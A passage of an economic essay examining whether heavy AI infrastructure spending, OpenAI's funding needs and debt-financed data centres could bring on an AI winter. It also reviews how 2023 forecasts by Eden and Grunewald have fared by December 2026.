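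A company that sells shares is more exposed, but a lower price does little harm by itself. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and now seeks $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It would have to sell about 1.6% of the company at that valuation, or about 3.2% if the valuation halved, which its owners could easily accept. The danger is that investors may refuse to buy at any price the owners would accept. The National Law Review reports that several well-known companies have already put their public offerings on hold.

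Debt is the most dangerous source of funding because lenders must be paid on time, even if customers do not come. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to build a data centre. It expects to earn $2 billion a year from renting out computing power and to spend $600 million on electricity and staff. That would leave $1.4 billion to cover $800 million in annual interest. If customers need only half the capacity, the company receives $1 billion and might still spend $500 million on running the site, which leaves $500 million to pay the same $800 million. The company will then run out of money, even if its chips work perfectly and AI models are better than ever.

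In Bank of America's survey, 38% of fund managers named the bonds of the large AI infrastructure companies as the most likely source of a crisis in the credit system, ahead of private lending at 30%. FinanzNachrichten's *Bank of America* notes that this shows the managers' mood and doesn't prove that a crisis is near. Rising interest rates add to the risk, and in early December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them again within days.

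Trouble would be most likely to spread through OpenAI. It has signed up for about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, the payments would come to about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. At the end of September it had more than $130 billion in reserve. If revenue didn't grow, that would cover the gap between revenue and these payments for less than a year, even if OpenAI had no other costs. The real payments are probably smaller at first, and OpenAI might persuade its suppliers to accept less. But it needs either fast growth or a lot of new money.

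Oracle would suffer first if OpenAI could not pay. It is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, according to *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026), and OpenAI may account for about half of its outstanding orders. Oracle would have half-finished buildings, debts and no obvious tenant. It would order fewer chips, so Nvidia would earn less and have less to invest in other AI companies. Lenders who had lost money on Oracle would charge those companies higher interest or stop lending to them.

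Investment could fall sharply, but this would be a winter only if the fall lasted and interest in AI fell too. Someone could buy the data centres cheaply from the lenders and rent out computing power for less than before, which would help the surviving laboratories and businesses. This would work for only a few years, because chips become outdated much faster than railway lines.

A lasting winter would therefore probably require the large, profitable companies to stop investing for years as well. They can afford to keep investing through a crash, but their willingness to do so depends on whether customers get enough from AI to pay for more of it, and that depends partly on how often it makes mistakes. So unreliability could determine how long a downturn lasts, even if debt or competition started it.

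### How the forecasts of 2023 have done

Enough time has passed since early 2023 to check several of Eden's and Grunewald's predictions.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eden: progress will slow because computing power is running out | Wrong so far |
| Eden: the world's computing power will grow at most a hundredfold | Undecided |
| Eden: a product that costs several times as much to run as web search has no chance | Wrong about customers, undecided about profits |
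| Eden: there will be another AI winter | Has not happened |
| Grunewald: ChatGPT and many similar products will be profitable within one or two years, if they are not already | Doubtful |
| Grunewald: investors stay with a technology that produces good results | Right until at least September 2026 |
| Grunewald: the chance of a winter by 2030 is 5% | Undecided |

Eden's hundredfold limit is hard to judge because he gave no date for it. A hundredfold increase between early 2023 and December 2026 would have required the world's supply to double about every seven months. The large companies' capital spending nearly tripled from 2024 to 2026, so the supply has grown fast, but that spending also pays for land, buildings and more expensive components.

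He was plainly wrong that expensive answers would keep customers away. OpenAI collected about $10 billion from them in a single quarter. But his point was about profit, and on that he has been more accurate than Grunewald, because OpenAI still loses large amounts of money more than three years later.

Grunewald's forecast may still be right about the cost of running ChatGPT, which is all his estimate covered. OpenAI does not publish the accounts needed to check this. The company's total losses are more relevant to the argument about a winter, because investors have to cover all of them.

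One outcome cannot prove Grunewald's 5% forecast right or wrong, since a winter that began in 2028 could be the unlikely case. If the forecast period ends at the start of 2030 and the risk is the same every year, the remaining chance is a little over 2%, because more than half the period has passed. The events of November are a good reason to put it higher, because a leading company is missing its targets and most fund managers expect someone to cut spending. They are a weaker reason to expect annual investment to halve, since none of the four largest spenders had announced such a cut by the end of October.

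### Current forecasts

Banks disagree about what will happen to share prices. Morgan Stanley's strategists think the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and Goldman Sachs expects the S&P 500 to reach 8,700 within a year. Both banks make money from clients who trade shares, and neither forecast is about whether AI works.

The research company Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk control. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, regards such setbacks as normal, since new technologies often go through a period of disillusionment before they become productive. He may be right, but expert systems would have fitted the same pattern in 1990, and most of the companies that made tools for them did not survive until the recovery.

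Even if Gartner is right and 40% of projects are cancelled, that would be a lower failure rate than Gill found among early expert systems, most of which had fallen into disuse by 1992. Cancelling a project also costs a company less than abandoning a system, because the company has not yet reorganised its work around the project.

The 52% of fund managers who expect a spending cut within six months may soon know whether they were right, because that period ends in May 2027. A small cut would be enough to prove them right. For example, if Microsoft alone cut its $170 billion by a fifth, the four companies' total spending would fall by less than 5%.
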